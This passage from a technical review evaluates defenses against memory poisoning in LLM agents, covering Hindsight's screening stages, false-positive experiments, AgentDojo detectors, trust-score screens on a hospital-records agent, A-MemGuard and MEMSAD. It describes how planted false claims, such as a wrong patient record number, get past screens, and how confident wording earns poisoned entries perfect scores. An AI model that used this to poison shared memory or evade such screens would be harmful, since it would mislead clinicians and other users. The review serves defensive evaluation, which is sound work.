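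This gap usually lasts seconds but can be much longer. According to Vectorize's *Changelog*, live requests have had priority over background writes for model-call slots since version 1.1.0, so background writes wait longer when the system is busy. A developer can also halve the cost of extraction by using a model provider's batch service, but results may take up to 24 hours, in which case two extra seconds of screening would make no practical difference.

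Most memories can wait for screening. The fact about Harbour Travel stays in the model's context during the employee's original conversation, and the request for a train only comes three weeks later. The delay matters more when several agents share a memory bank, because one may need a fact that another learned a few seconds ago.

A memory system could close the gap by storing text at once and screening it afterwards, but agents could read the unscreened text in the meantime. Vectorize explains that Hindsight begins combining new facts with older ones into broader "observations" as soon as a write finishes. If a memory were rejected after that, the system would have to repair the observations too. Hindsight can do this, because deleting a memory makes it rebuild the affected observations from the remaining sources, but it can't take back an email the agent sent before the deletion.

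Memory Defense avoids this problem by screening before storage. It is unclear whether it screens a background write before the text enters the queue or after the worker takes it out. In the first case, the application still waits for the screen, and only extraction moves to the background. In the second, unscreened text sits in the queue, and Hindsight will return it to an application that requests the text along with the status. This could expose a password, but it wouldn't help someone poison the agent's memory, because the agent does not search the queue.

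Background writes also make it easier to miss a refusal. In a foreground write, according to Vectorize's *Other Detectors*, the application receives an error listing the violations if the screen blocks every item in the request. If the screen blocks only some items, the rest go through and the request succeeds. (Until version 0.10.2, a partly blocked request could also return its results in the wrong order, so an application that matched results to items by position might have misidentified the item that failed.) After a background write, the application has already moved on, so it has to check the status or the security log to find a refusal.

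Hindsight does not rescan existing memories when a developer turns on a screening stage, and it has no read-time filter, so any poisoned memory already in the bank stays readable until someone removes it.

### Errors in earlier versions

The changelog is a rare record of the mistakes a screen makes in use, though it includes no rates. Before version 0.10.1, Hindsight sometimes redacted technical numbers as credit card numbers. The free version's documentation describes the card pattern as 13 to 19 digits with regular separators, and many harmless numbers are that long, such as current timestamps in milliseconds, which have 13 digits. An agent that stores server logs or order numbers would run into this error far more often than one that stores people's email style preferences.

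Before version 0.9.2, Hindsight failed to detect secrets directly next to Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, so it could miss a secret even when no one was trying to evade screening. Many patterns require a token to begin and end at a word boundary, and software that treats these characters as letters finds no boundary between them and the token. English test cases would not have revealed the problem, so recall measured on English text can be badly wrong for an assistant that handles Japanese.

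The same version fixed a more serious error. If a mistake in a developer's policy made it unreadable to Hindsight, Hindsight skipped screening and stored everything, so the bank's bypass rate was 100% however good its patterns were. Someone reading the policy might not have noticed the problem. Hindsight now refuses writes when it can't read the policy.

### Reducing false positives

Only the size check has a setting that developers can adjust. Vectorize considers the 200 KB default conservative and says that banks for long transcripts or knowledge-base articles commonly use limits between 500 KB and 1 MB. It recommends observing a week of normal traffic, finding the size that 99% of items stay below, and setting the limit to about twice that.

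The number of remaining false positives depends on how quickly very large items become rare. If every doubling in size beyond the 99% mark halves the share of items that are larger, 0.5% of items would still exceed the new limit. That is 50 in every 10,000, which is a lot for a single check. The share is probably much smaller for most banks, and a developer can count it from the same week of traffic.

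A 200 KB limit is about three times the Guard's, which is reasonable because it applies to raw text before extraction, whereas the Guard measures the finished entry. Raising it further would weaken security only slightly, since the check looks at each item separately and doesn't cap the total. Vectorize recommends that someone review any item above 1 MB even under a higher limit. Without quarantine, however, the reviewer has nothing to release, so someone has to resubmit any legitimate transcript that the screen blocked.

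Developers have much less control over the LLM screen. They can't adjust how strict it is, so if they get repeated false positives, they have to contact Vectorize support, which can change the model's instructions or exclude a type of content. The security log does include the model's reason for each match, which a classifier usually doesn't provide, but the stated reason may not be the real cause of the decision.

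Some false positives will be hard to avoid whatever instructions the screen is given. If the employee tells the assistant that staff get 10% off at Harbour Travel with a certain code, the code looks like a credential, and in a sense it is one. But it is also the main thing the assistant needs to remember. A stricter screen would protect more real access codes but also lose more discount codes.

Customers also cannot exempt a specific token from redaction by themselves. Vectorize argues that most "legitimate" tokens in agent memory are leaks waiting to happen. This is probably right for private keys but less convincing for the whole catalog. The 220 formats include several keys that their providers label as public or publishable, and a rule called "IP Public", which presumably matches public internet addresses. An administrator may reasonably want an agent to remember a server's address, and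 this rule would remove the only useful part of that note.

Hindsight also doesn't seem to have a way to test a stage before enforcing it. A developer can set most stages to "allow", but the security log records only writes that the screen redacted or blocked, so a stage set to "allow" leaves no entries to count. The best substitute is probably a separate test bank, since each bank has its own policy. A developer can copy a few hundred known harmless writes into it, turn on every stage and see which writes the screen redacts or blocks. The LLM screen requires one model call per write, but the test would give the false positive rate, which Vectorize has not published.

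### Whether redacted text can be recovered

Hindsight replaces a redacted string with a marker before extraction. If the screen removes the Harbour Travel code, the extraction model receives text saying that staff get a discount with a redacted code. It may store that sentence or discard it as not worth keeping, so a mistaken redaction can lose the surrounding information as well as the string.

The FAQ contradicts itself about whether the original string is kept, so it is unclear whether anyone can restore it. In its answer about false positives from the LLM screen, Vectorize says the security event preserves the original for review. Later in the FAQ, it says that it never retains plaintext and that the log holds only a fingerprint with a recognizable prefix and the first and last four characters of the secret. The page on redaction matches the second answer and also mentions a hash of the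 original content. Neither a fingerprint nor a hash would normally let a reviewer restore a lost sentence or code.

The second answer is more likely to be current. An earlier version of Hindsight kept plaintext credentials so that it could check with the provider whether a leaked key still worked, but Vectorize removed this feature after customers raised compliance objections. The promise to preserve originals may be left over from that time. The guide to building policies also seems to be out of date, because it still lists an identity obtained by contacting the provider, although Vectorize now says it never contacts the provider.

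If the plaintext is gone, it can be recovered only if the application kept its own copy of the conversation. The security log records where in the original text each match occurred, so a reviewer who has that copy can find the missing string quickly. But the copy also contains every real secret that the screen removed, so it needs at least as much protection as the memory bank.

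## Four defenses tested on conversations without an attacker

Neither OWASP nor Vectorize has published a false positive rate for a realistic volume of ordinary conversation. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports one for each of four simple defenses. Three screen memories before storage, and the fourth filters them at retrieval. The experiment includes no attacks, so every memory a defense blocks or withholds is a false positive. Nearly everything a real agent saves is also harmless, so the results reflect what its operator would experience most of the time.

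### How the experiment isolates a defense

LoCoMo is a public set of ten long conversations, each with questions about what the speakers said. Bhowmik used the opening 150 turns of each of the first five conversations, or 750 turns in total. The agent reads one turn at a time. After each turn, a language model decides whether anything is worth remembering, and a memory system called Mem0 stores the result. The agent then answers each question using the ten most similar entries in memory.

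Shortening the five conversations to their first 150 turns left only 266 of the 999 questions with all their evidence. Bhowmik discarded the others, since no agent could answer them, and dropped another 11 by capping each conversation at 75 questions. Of the remaining 255, 200 are core questions, whose answers are in the conversation, and 55 are adversarial questions, which the agent should decline to answer.

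Bhowmik tested the agent without a defense, with each defense alone and with all four together, keeping the model, memory system, questions and grading the same. Each condition had three runs because identical runs gave different results even at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output. When Bhowmik repeated the undefended run on a single conversation, the agent stored as many as 34 more memories in one run than in another, and its core accuracy differed by as much as 7.6 points. Bhowmik therefore counted a core answer as correct only if it was right in at least two of the three runs, then compared the result for each question with the undefended result for the same question.

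The four defenses are minimal versions of published ideas:

- Sanitization compares each turn with eight regular expressions for injection phrases and blocks any match.
- The provenance check blocks every turn that did not come from the user.
- The LLM check sends each turn to the agent's own language model, with the speaker's name but none of the surrounding conversation. It blocks the turn if the model calls it suspicious. If the call fails, the turn goes through.
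- The reranker is a read-time filter. Despite its name, it only keeps or drops memories. It sends each of the ten retrieved memories to the model separately, with a warning that some memories may be planted. The model sees neither the user's question nor the turn that the memory came from.

All three write-time defenses act before extraction, so a false positive loses every fact in the turn.

### No false positives in 750 turns

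| Defense | Stage | False positives | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Write | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Provenance check | Write | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| LLM check | Write | 0 of 2,250 turns | 1.2% |
| Reranker | Read | 756 of 7,650 judged memories (9.9%) | 2.7% |

The zero false positive rates for the write-time defenses are less certain than 2,250 turns would suggest, because each defense screened the same 750 turns three times. The LLM check received the same isolated text in every run, at temperature 0, so the second and third runs add very little evidence. The right count is 0 of 750 distinct turns, which gives an exact 95% interval with an upper limit of 0.49% for the false positive rate. That limit is probably too low, since the 750 turns come from only five conversations and turns in the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

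If the true false-positive rate were 0.49%, a screen would reject about 49 of every 10,000 legitimate writes, and most of its alarms would be false if poisoning were rare. The experiment also can't show whether the regular expressions or the LLM check would make fewer mistakes on this kind of text, because neither made any.

### Why higher accuracy is not a benefit here

With the LLM check on, the agent's core accuracy was 3.1 points higher than with no defense. The check removed no turns, so it can't have changed what the agent stored, and Bhowmik attributes the gain to variation between runs.

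The other two write-time defenses also blocked nothing, yet accuracy was 1.8 points higher with sanitization and 1.9 points higher with the provenance check. On 200 core questions, even a 3.1-point difference is about six questions, and rerunning the undefended agent on one conversation can change its accuracy by more than that.

The experiment could also easily miss a real loss of one or two points, because its 95% intervals extend roughly four points on either side.

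### What the extra tokens do and don't measure

Sanitization and the provenance check add no tokens because they never call a model. The LLM check adds one call per turn, and the reranker adds ten per question. Running all four defenses together adds 4.1%, close to the 3.9% sum of their separate overheads.

These percentages are low partly because the rest of the system uses so many tokens. The undefended agent used 24.6 million tokens over its three runs, or roughly 10,900 per turn when the tokens used to answer questions are included. The LLM check's overhead of 1.2% is therefore about 130 tokens per turn. Adding 130 tokens to the one-item write in Vectorize's sample response, which used about 3,200 tokens, would be an overhead of 4%. The same check would therefore add a higher percentage to a memory system that uses fewer tokens, and a longer screening prompt would raise it further.

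Bhowmik doesn't report dollar costs, because providers' prices change, or latency, because the provider's rate limits delayed some calls and inflated the times. The lack of latency figures is a significant gap for the reranker, because the user is waiting while the agent retrieves memories, whereas a write-time check can run in the background. At the speed Vectorize claims for its own LLM screen, ten calls in sequence would add 5 to 20 s to an answer, so a 2.7% increase in tokens could mean a much larger increase in waiting time.

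### A borderline loss of accuracy from the reranker

The reranker was the only defense that interfered with the agent's memory. It dropped 9.9% of the memories it judged, withheld at least one memory on 45% of questions, and lowered core accuracy by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.05 to 9.0). With it on, 17 core questions went from right to wrong and 7 went from wrong to right. An exact test on those 24 questions gives a p-value of 0.064, so the evidence that the reranker lowers accuracy is borderline.

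The best evidence that the reranker reduces accuracy is that accuracy fell in all six runs that used it, three with it alone and three with all four defenses. The other defenses blocked nothing, so the last three runs in effect repeated the first three. However, Bhowmik compared all six with the same three undefended runs, so they are not six independent confirmations. The effect also varied between conversations, from a loss of 13.2 points to an apparent gain of 6.1 points. An exact test that treats each conversation as one observation gives a p-value of 0.375, although with only five conversations the lowest possible value was 0.0625.

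Every condition used the same model, so a change of model can't explain the loss. Keeping the model fixed matters because it determines what the agent remembers as well as how it answers. With the larger Gemini model that Bhowmik tried first, the agent stored 82 and 67 memories from two of the conversations. With a smaller Gemini model and a higher output limit, it stored 309 and 282 from the same text. Only 4 of 300 extraction calls had come close to the old limit, so the limit explains little of the gap. Bhowmik can't tell whether the rest came from the model itself or from output that Mem0 discarded.

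Repeating the runs removed one false finding. In the first run, the reranker appeared to make the agent 4.4 points worse at declining adversarial questions. In the next two runs, the changes were +1.2 points and zero. Sanitization never blocked anything, yet one of its runs showed a 5.6-point drop.

The reranker's drop rate ranged from 1.5% to 19.3% across its 15 runs on single conversations, so the 9.9% rate does not appear to be fixed. Bhowmik tested only one model and warns that another might judge the same memories differently, so a developer who changes the agent's model should measure the rate again.

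### Why accuracy misses withheld memories

The reranker dropped 9.9% of memories, but 45% of questions lost at least one because it judged ten memories per question. If the drops had been independent, about 65% of questions would have lost at least one. The actual share was lower, probably because the drops clustered on certain questions.

Bhowmik audited 50 randomly chosen drops by hand, without seeing how the agent had answered, and found that the memory's content did not justify 48 of them. Of these, 31 involved memories that had nothing to do with the question, so withholding them did no visible harm. The other 17 involved relevant memories, but only 4 were cases where the undefended agent answered correctly and the defended agent did not.

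A filter can wrongly withhold many memories and barely change the accuracy score, because most of the ten retrieved memories aren't needed for the answer. When a needed memory is withheld, another may contain the same fact, or the model may get the answer wrong with or without it.

The adversarial questions are even less informative about the loss of useful memory, because an agent gets them right by declining to answer. A filter that withheld every memory would probably score very well. The undefended agent already declined at least 98.5% of these questions in every run, which left almost no room for improvement.

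The score also depends on which questions LoCoMo includes. Withholding a note that the user is vegetarian does not affect the answer to a question about where someone went on holiday, but it matters when the same user asks for a restaurant. Bhowmik therefore recommends reporting the rate of false blocks and drops alongside accuracy. The share of affected questions is also useful, since it is closer to what a user would experience than the share of affected memories.

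### Different mistakes at writing and retrieval

Wrongly blocking a memory before storage loses it permanently, unless the application has kept the original conversation. A memory wrongly dropped at retrieval stays in the store, so a developer can restore access by turning the filter off. But the reranker evaluates a memory every time the agent retrieves it, so it can repeat the same mistake across several questions. It dropped each memory it flagged 2.2 times on average.

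The reranker also has less context. In the Harbour Travel example, a write-time check would process the message in which the employee mentions the agency while asking about an expenses form. The reranker would receive only a warning that some memories may be planted, followed by a short sentence naming the company's travel agency, which looks a lot like an advertisement out of context.

This explanation for the difference in error rates is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The LLM check and the reranker use different prompts and different inputs, and the reranker's warning might make the model treat the same text as suspicious at either stage. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the same prompt on the same text at both stages. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original turn, which would use more tokens, but has not tested this.

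### How far friendly chat resembles other memory

The zero for sanitization is probably the result least likely to carry over to other agents. LoCoMo consists mostly of friendly conversation, in which people rarely mention system prompts or ignoring instructions, so the eight regular expressions had almost nothing to match. A security team's assistant would store many more such phrases.

A larger test on ordinary chat found a similarly low false-positive rate. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) loaded chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, into a memory system called Aegis. Its write screen refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges (0.088%). The refused exchanges were about deployment settings and contained strings that looked like passwords, so the mistakes almost entirely affected technical users. None of the refused text was in a session that contained an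 answer, so the benchmark score did not change.

Karunanidhi develops Aegis. The effective sample is smaller than the number of exchanges, because some exchanges appear in the histories for several questions. The result is also weak evidence about LLM filters, because Aegis calls its model only for text that is untrusted, shared between agents or already flagged by a rule, and these exchanges came from trusted, private conversations. The 0.088% is therefore essentially a false positive rate for pattern rules. The full screen flagged 1.5% of NotInject, the set of harmless sentences with trigger words.

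The provenance check's false positive rate of zero is uninformative because the check could not have blocked anything. LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, and Bhowmik's check treated every turn as the user's. In an agent that also reads email and web pages, the check would block every memory from those sources, so its false positive rate would equal the share of legitimate memories that come from them.

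Karunanidhi measured what can happen when a system distrusts useful sources, though at retrieval rather than before storage. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. In one setting, an untrusted memory loses 0.245 points for its source compared with a memory from the user's own conversation, while similarity can contribute at most 0.45 points. To rank higher, the untrusted memory therefore needs a similarity lead of more than 0.544, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With about 250 memories per question, a memory from a trusted source was always similar enough to outrank it.

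To test how much trust weighting could reduce accuracy, Karunanidhi labeled the memories containing the answers as untrusted and planted no false ones. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and no relevant memory reached the model for any of 120 questions. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer, but the memory was almost useless. A lower weight on trust avoided most of the drop in accuracy but gave no measurable protection when Karunanidhi did plant false memories.

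Bhowmik's experiment contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether any of the four defenses blocks enough of them to justify its drawbacks. A useful screen must perform well on harmless text, but a screen that approved everything would have had the same false positive rate and token overhead as sanitization. In Karunanidhi's test, the Aegis screen refused none of the 360 planted falsehoods.

### AgentDojo and later measurements

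The best-known earlier result on harmless tasks is far worse. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that use tools for office work, banking and travel bookings. Without any attack, an agent running GPT-4o completed 69.0% of 97 tasks. Adding a prompt injection detector from Protect AI lowered this to 41.5%. The researchers concluded that the detector had too many false positives.

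The AgentDojo results differ from Bhowmik's partly because the AgentDojo detector checked the output of every tool call and stopped the agent at the first flag, so one false positive lost the whole task. After a false positive from a memory screen, the agent loses one turn and carries on. AgentDojo also requires the agent to read emails, web pages and files, which contain more instructions than friendly chat does.

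The detector removed about 40% of the successes, but it could have done so while wrongly flagging far fewer than 40% of the texts it read. If, for illustration, a task that would otherwise succeed had four tool outputs, each with the same independent chance of a false alarm, a rate of roughly 12% per output would be enough to cause this loss. That is close to the 13.8% that Li and Liu found for Protect AI's classifier on ordinary harmless text.

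Results since then vary widely between detectors. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Without an attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defense, 41.7% with Meta's PromptGuard and only 1.7% with Protect AI's detector. PromptGuard did surprisingly well, given that it flagged 73% of ordinary harmless text in Li and Liu's 2024 test. Ma and colleagues probably used a later version.

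LLM filters have done much better on AgentDojo. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.07% for a filter that uses GPT-4o to look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. Bhowmik's LLM check blocked nothing in 750 turns, which is consistent with a rate this low, even though AgentDojo's text is harder, but also with one several times higher. The 2024 AgentDojo result is clearly no longer a good guide to every detector's effect on ordinary tasks, but it is still a good reason to test a particular detector on the agent's own tasks before turning it on.

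Several newer defenses for agent memory have some evidence about harmless use, but its quality varies. The abstract of *A-MemGuard*, which compares related memories to find anomalies, mentions only "a minimal utility cost". *MemLineage* (2026) reports no false positives for a defense that tracks where each memory came from and refuses actions based on untrusted ones. However, its harmless tests followed fixed scripts, such as retrieving a trusted instruction to send an email and then sending it, and real users would produce cases that the scripts left out. The same tests included a cruder defense that withheld all memories. It stopped every memory attack but also failed every harmless task that depended on memory.

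*MemShield* calibrates its LLM judge to keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit. Such guarantees normally hold only when new conversations resemble the calibration sample, so a judge calibrated on friendly chat might exceed the limit on a security team's conversations.

A detector's measured false positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless sessions it is tested on. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for agents that leak data after reading a poisoned memory. Its first reported false positive rate came from sessions in which the agent had received poisoned memories but had not leaked anything. A later test used ordinary sessions, in which agents running on 13 different models had to recall stored facts, such as a project deadline, and email their team. The detector flagged every session in which the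 agent recalled a memory before sending the message, because it checked only the sequence of operations, not the recipient's address. It therefore produced more false positives for models that routinely check memory before they write, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though users would want that behavior.

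## Trust scores in an agent for hospital records

Bhowmik's LLM check gives a yes-or-no answer for each turn. A screen can also combine several checks into a score and store a memory only if the score is high enough. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested such a screen on an agent for hospital records. With one model, the screen rejected every candidate memory. With another, it stored 54 poisoned memories, all with perfect scores.

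### How the screen calculates a score

Clinicians ask the agent questions, such as how long a patient's last stay in intensive care was, and the agent answers by writing code that searches a database. It can save the question, the background knowledge it used and the code as a memory. All staff share these memories, so the agent can reuse code it wrote for someone else. For each new question, it retrieves the memories with the most similar wording and uses them as worked examples.

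The attacker is a user with no special access who asks plausible questions that contain a false claim about which number a patient's data is stored under. If the agent saves the claim, a doctor who later asks about that patient may get another patient's results.

The screen has two layers. The first, called the guard, looks for suspicious phrases in the question and can use a language model to classify it. If the question passes, the agent answers it, and the guard checks whether the code is safe and relevant.

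The second layer gives the candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. It starts with the guard's assessment and adjusts it by comparing the answer with the test's answer key and searching for known poisoning patterns. It can also run the code again in isolation. Only memories with high scores enter the store. A hospital has no answer key for new questions, so the screen had more information in this test than it would in use.

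### Two runs that failed in opposite ways

Each run used a set of 101 poisoned queries, and the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 (scores 0 to 0.4) | 69 (scores 0.28 to 0.40) |
| Stored | 0 | 82 (all scored 1.0) |
| Poisoned memories stored | 0 | 54 |
| Benign memories stored | 0 | 28 |

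With GPT-4o-mini, the memory stayed empty, and Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues say that the screen rejected benign entries too. The screen kept out all the poisoned entries, but turning the memory off would have done the same. The scoring layer explicitly blocked only 2 of the 101 poisoned queries. The researchers think the guard stopped many of the others earlier, but they do not explain what the other 21 rejected entries were.

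Losing legitimate memories can also make an agent easier to attack. In separate tests without the screen, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time when its memory started empty, but only 6.7% when it started with six legitimate memories, two of them about the patient in question. The legitimate memories were usually closer to the doctor's wording, so the agent retrieved them instead of the poisoned ones. Attack success rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three. These tests used only one pair of patients, but they suggest that a false positive can make a later bypass more damaging.

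With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent did have a memory to use, but 66% of it was poisoned.

### Limits on the false positive rate

Neither run gives a usable false positive rate, because the paper doesn't report how many rejected entries were benign. In the first run, the scoring layer rejected every benign entry. An exact 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would start at 16% if there were two such entries and at 84% if there were 21.

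The second run allows a rough calculation. If $b$ of the 69 rejected entries were benign, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{b}{b + 28}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{69 - b}{(69 - b) + 54}$$

| Benign entries among the 69 rejected | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% |
| 22 | 44% | 47% |
| 69 | 71% | 0% |

The top row is unlikely. If each of the 101 poisoned queries produced at most one candidate memory, at most 47 of the rejected entries were poisoned, because the other 54 were stored. At least 22 rejected entries were then benign, so the false positive rate was at least 44% and recall was at most 47%. A screen that rejected 69 of the 151 entries at random would average about 46% on both measures. On this assumption, the trust score did about as well as chance at best. That best case is also quite plausible, since it requires exactly 101 poisoned and 50 benign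 candidates.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues report no false positives in this run, but they use the term for entries that the screen accepted despite a low score. The result therefore confirms only that the software applied its own threshold.

### Why moving the threshold would not have helped

In the Gemini run, no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned entries that were accepted from the 28 benign ones, because all 82 scored exactly 1.0. Any threshold above 0.4 and up to 1.0 would have accepted the same 82 entries. A higher threshold would have rejected everything, as in the first run, and a lower one would have also accepted some of the rejected entries.

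The screen's read-time filter has the same problem. It lowers each memory's trust score with age and withholds memories whose scores fall too low. But a poisoned memory and a benign one saved on the same day both start with a score of 1.0, and their scores fall at the same rate. When the researchers simulated this filter with a threshold of 0.5, it withheld none of the 82 memories.

A score could instead change with evidence from later use. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the results of checks with each memory, along with how often the agent has used it and which other memories it conflicts with. In tests on coding and web tasks, filtering memories once was not the main source of its gains. But these tests measured how well agents completed tasks, so they don't show whether the method would catch poisoned memories.

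### Whether the score measured confidence

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that their defense worked as a "confidence filter" and not a "security filter". They argue that well-phrased attacks passed because the model was confident in them. This explanation is plausible, especially since the same model answered the questions and judged the results.

The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. In the guard, each failed check subtracts a fixed penalty, so a score of 1.0 may only mean that no check failed. The guard's output checks test whether the code is safe and relevant, and code that retrieves the wrong patient's data can be both. If that is what happened, a model with better-calibrated confidence would help very little unless the screen also used it to check whether the claim about the patient was true.

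A software fault may also have contributed. The researchers recognized the 54 poisoned entries by a marker that is on the guard's own list of suspicious phrases, but they don't explain why the phrase check let them through. They also don't say how these entries fared against the answer key. They planned to test parts of the defense separately, compare thresholds and measure running time, but they report none of these results, so the experiment provides no latency figure.

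*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) provides more direct evidence that confident wording can raise a trust score. Singh used a language model to estimate the reliability of statements from their wording. False statements written in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote the false statements and designed the scoring method, so the result shows that an attacker could exploit such a score, but not how often a deployed screen would fail.

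Relying on confidence can also cause false positives. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of agents that debate a question and share a memory. An overconfident reviewer in such a group can veto a correct contribution because its author sounded unsure. A nurse's note that a patient "probably" reacted badly to a drug could be rejected in the same way, even though the note is accurate partly because it expresses doubt.

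### Calibrating a threshold on harmless memories

Both models in the hospital experiment are badly out of date, and newer ones would probably detect more of the attacks. A developer still has to choose a threshold for whichever model does the scoring. One way is to score memories known to be harmless and set the threshold so that the screen flags only a few of them.

When *MemShield* retrieves four memories, its judge estimates the probability that each is malicious, and the highest estimate becomes the score for the batch. Calibrating the threshold on 30 clean batches should keep the judge's false positive rate below about 8.2% (5% plus 1/31). When the judge ran on Mistral-7B, a small open model, its estimates clustered near 1.0, so calibration set the threshold at 1.0 and the judge caught no attacks. Developers can spot this problem before an attack by checking the calibrated threshold.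 A larger model did not necessarily judge better, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 caught 31% of attacks and the 8-billion-parameter version caught 64%.

A second detector, which looks at who wrote the memories and when, raised *MemShield*'s recall to 99% for attacks that plant several related memories. But the whole system flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average, more than the 8.2% limit. This is probably because the limit covers only the judge, while the second detector has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches. With Mistral-7B, whose judge could not flag anything, the system flagged 6.4% of clean batches.

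Calibrating the threshold would not have fixed the hospital screen. If 22 of the 50 benign entries in the Gemini run did score 0.4 or less, the threshold would have to be low enough to accept at least 20 of them to keep the false positive rate below 5%. All 54 poisoned entries would still pass at that threshold.

Meng and colleagues score a new entry by how much it would disturb the existing memory, for example by changing the results of other agents' searches, without asking a model to judge the entry. The threshold is the running median of scores for recently accepted entries. The method adds less than 5% to latency and uses no extra tokens. It may work less well for a hospital agent, because an important correction should change what other users find.

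### Comparing memories with each other

*A-MemGuard* has been tried on the same kind of hospital agent. It works at retrieval, when several memories can be compared. The model writes a separate line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, and a judge model summarizes the consensus. The system drops any memory whose reasoning disagrees with that consensus and saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson" to check later plans against.

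The developers tested two models, each with two methods of searching memory (DPR and REALM):

| Model and search method | Attack success, undefended to defended | Accuracy on harmless questions, undefended to defended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% to 36.2% | 83.0% to 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% to 36.2% | 62.5% to 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% to 12.8% | 76.6% to 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% to 6.4% | 48.9% to 39.2% |

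The abstract's claimed reduction of more than 95% fits the share of attacks that get a poisoned memory past the check, but not the share shown here, which counts attacks that make the agent do the wrong thing. "Minimal utility cost" also understates the loss in two of the four configurations, where accuracy fell by about 10 and 12 points. The attack percentages are consistent with only 47 test questions, so a loss of that size would be five or six questions.

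The developers also tried measuring disagreement by embedding distance, with a fixed threshold. Across five thresholds, attack success stayed between 72% and 100%, while accuracy on harmless questions was only 47% to 53%. They therefore chose a judge that gives a yes-or-no answer. This requires no threshold, but developers then have no simple way to make the check more or less strict.

With four memories, the method makes the clinician wait for at least nine model calls: four to produce the reasoning, one for the consensus and four for the comparisons. Token use rose from about 3,600 to 7,800 in the hospital test.

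*A-MemGuard* also assumes that most of the memory is legitimate. In the store from the Gemini run, where two thirds of the entries were poisoned, the consensus could easily have favored the attacker. Even in a clean store, a correct memory about an unusual patient might differ from the majority and be dropped. The adaptation tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one memory, because there is nothing to compare it with.

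Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated *A-MemGuard* in an independent test reported in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. Their own screen, which combines weighted signals without calling a model, takes less than a millisecond per write. It had no false positives on 326 benign records, so the exact 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is 1.1%, which is far more informative than any result from the hospital runs.

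### Checking the source and the claim

Another approach is to base trust partly on provenance, which an attacker can't change by rewording the text. Singh caps a memory's trust at the level assigned to its source, however confident the text sounds. In simulations, 50 false statements from a low-trust source failed to overturn a belief supported by four trusted sources. But the cap suppressed true corrections from low-trust sources, reducing accuracy in those cases from 100% to 54%. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, and the defense failed completely when false statements arrived through a trusted tool, unless the system traced them to their original source. *Forget to Improve* (2026) found that provenance was the most important component of a combined score. Without it, about 80% of injections succeeded.

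Provenance would help much less in the hospital experiment, because the attacker and the doctors are all ordinary users of the same system. *MemLineage* attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry, which adds less than a millisecond per operation. Investigators could use the signature to trace a false claim to an account, but an attacker with a valid account could still sign the claim.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such claims against a reference database that the agent can't change. They have not built this check, but it would address the actual failure, since whether a patient's data has moved doesn't depend on how the claim is worded. It could also reduce false positives. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate records, and a pattern filter would probably reject a legitimate note about a merger because it looks much like the attack. A lookup could confirm the merger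 and let the note through, probably with far less delay than a call to a language model.

The check would work only for claims that the reference database covers. A company could check the employee's statement about Harbour Travel against its list of approved suppliers, but it has no official record of who prefers morning trains. The database also has to be up to date. If the agent tried to save a true note about a merger before the hospital updated the record, the note would be a false positive.

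## Embedding tests and LLM checks compared in MEMSAD

Few agents have an official record to check a claim against, but many memory systems already compute an embedding of every entry to find relevant memories. A screen can reuse these embeddings with very little extra computation. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) introduces such a screen and compares it with an LLM check that took over 1,000 times as long. The embedding test missed many attacks. The LLM check made no mistakes, although the test memories made its task unusually easy.

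### How MEMSAD scores a memory

In the main test, each embedding is a vector of 384 numbers. The cosine similarity between two embeddings measures how alike their texts are. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and usually much lower for unrelated texts. When a user asks a question, the memory system embeds it and retrieves the most similar memories, five in these tests.

A poisoned memory does nothing unless the agent retrieves it, so it has to be similar to the questions the attacker is targeting. MEMSAD treats this similarity as the warning sign. It keeps a rolling list $H$ of recent questions and checks each candidate memory $c$ in four steps:

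1. It computes the candidate's embedding, $E(c)$.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between the candidate and every question in $H$.
3. It averages the highest similarity and the mean similarity to get the anomaly score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H}\cos(E(c),E(q)) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H}\cos(E(c),E(q))$$

4. It rejects the candidate if $s(c) > \hat\mu + \kappa\hat\sigma$.

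Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known harmless memories (50 in the main test), and $\kappa$ sets how lenient the screen is. Gowda normally uses $\kappa = 2$.

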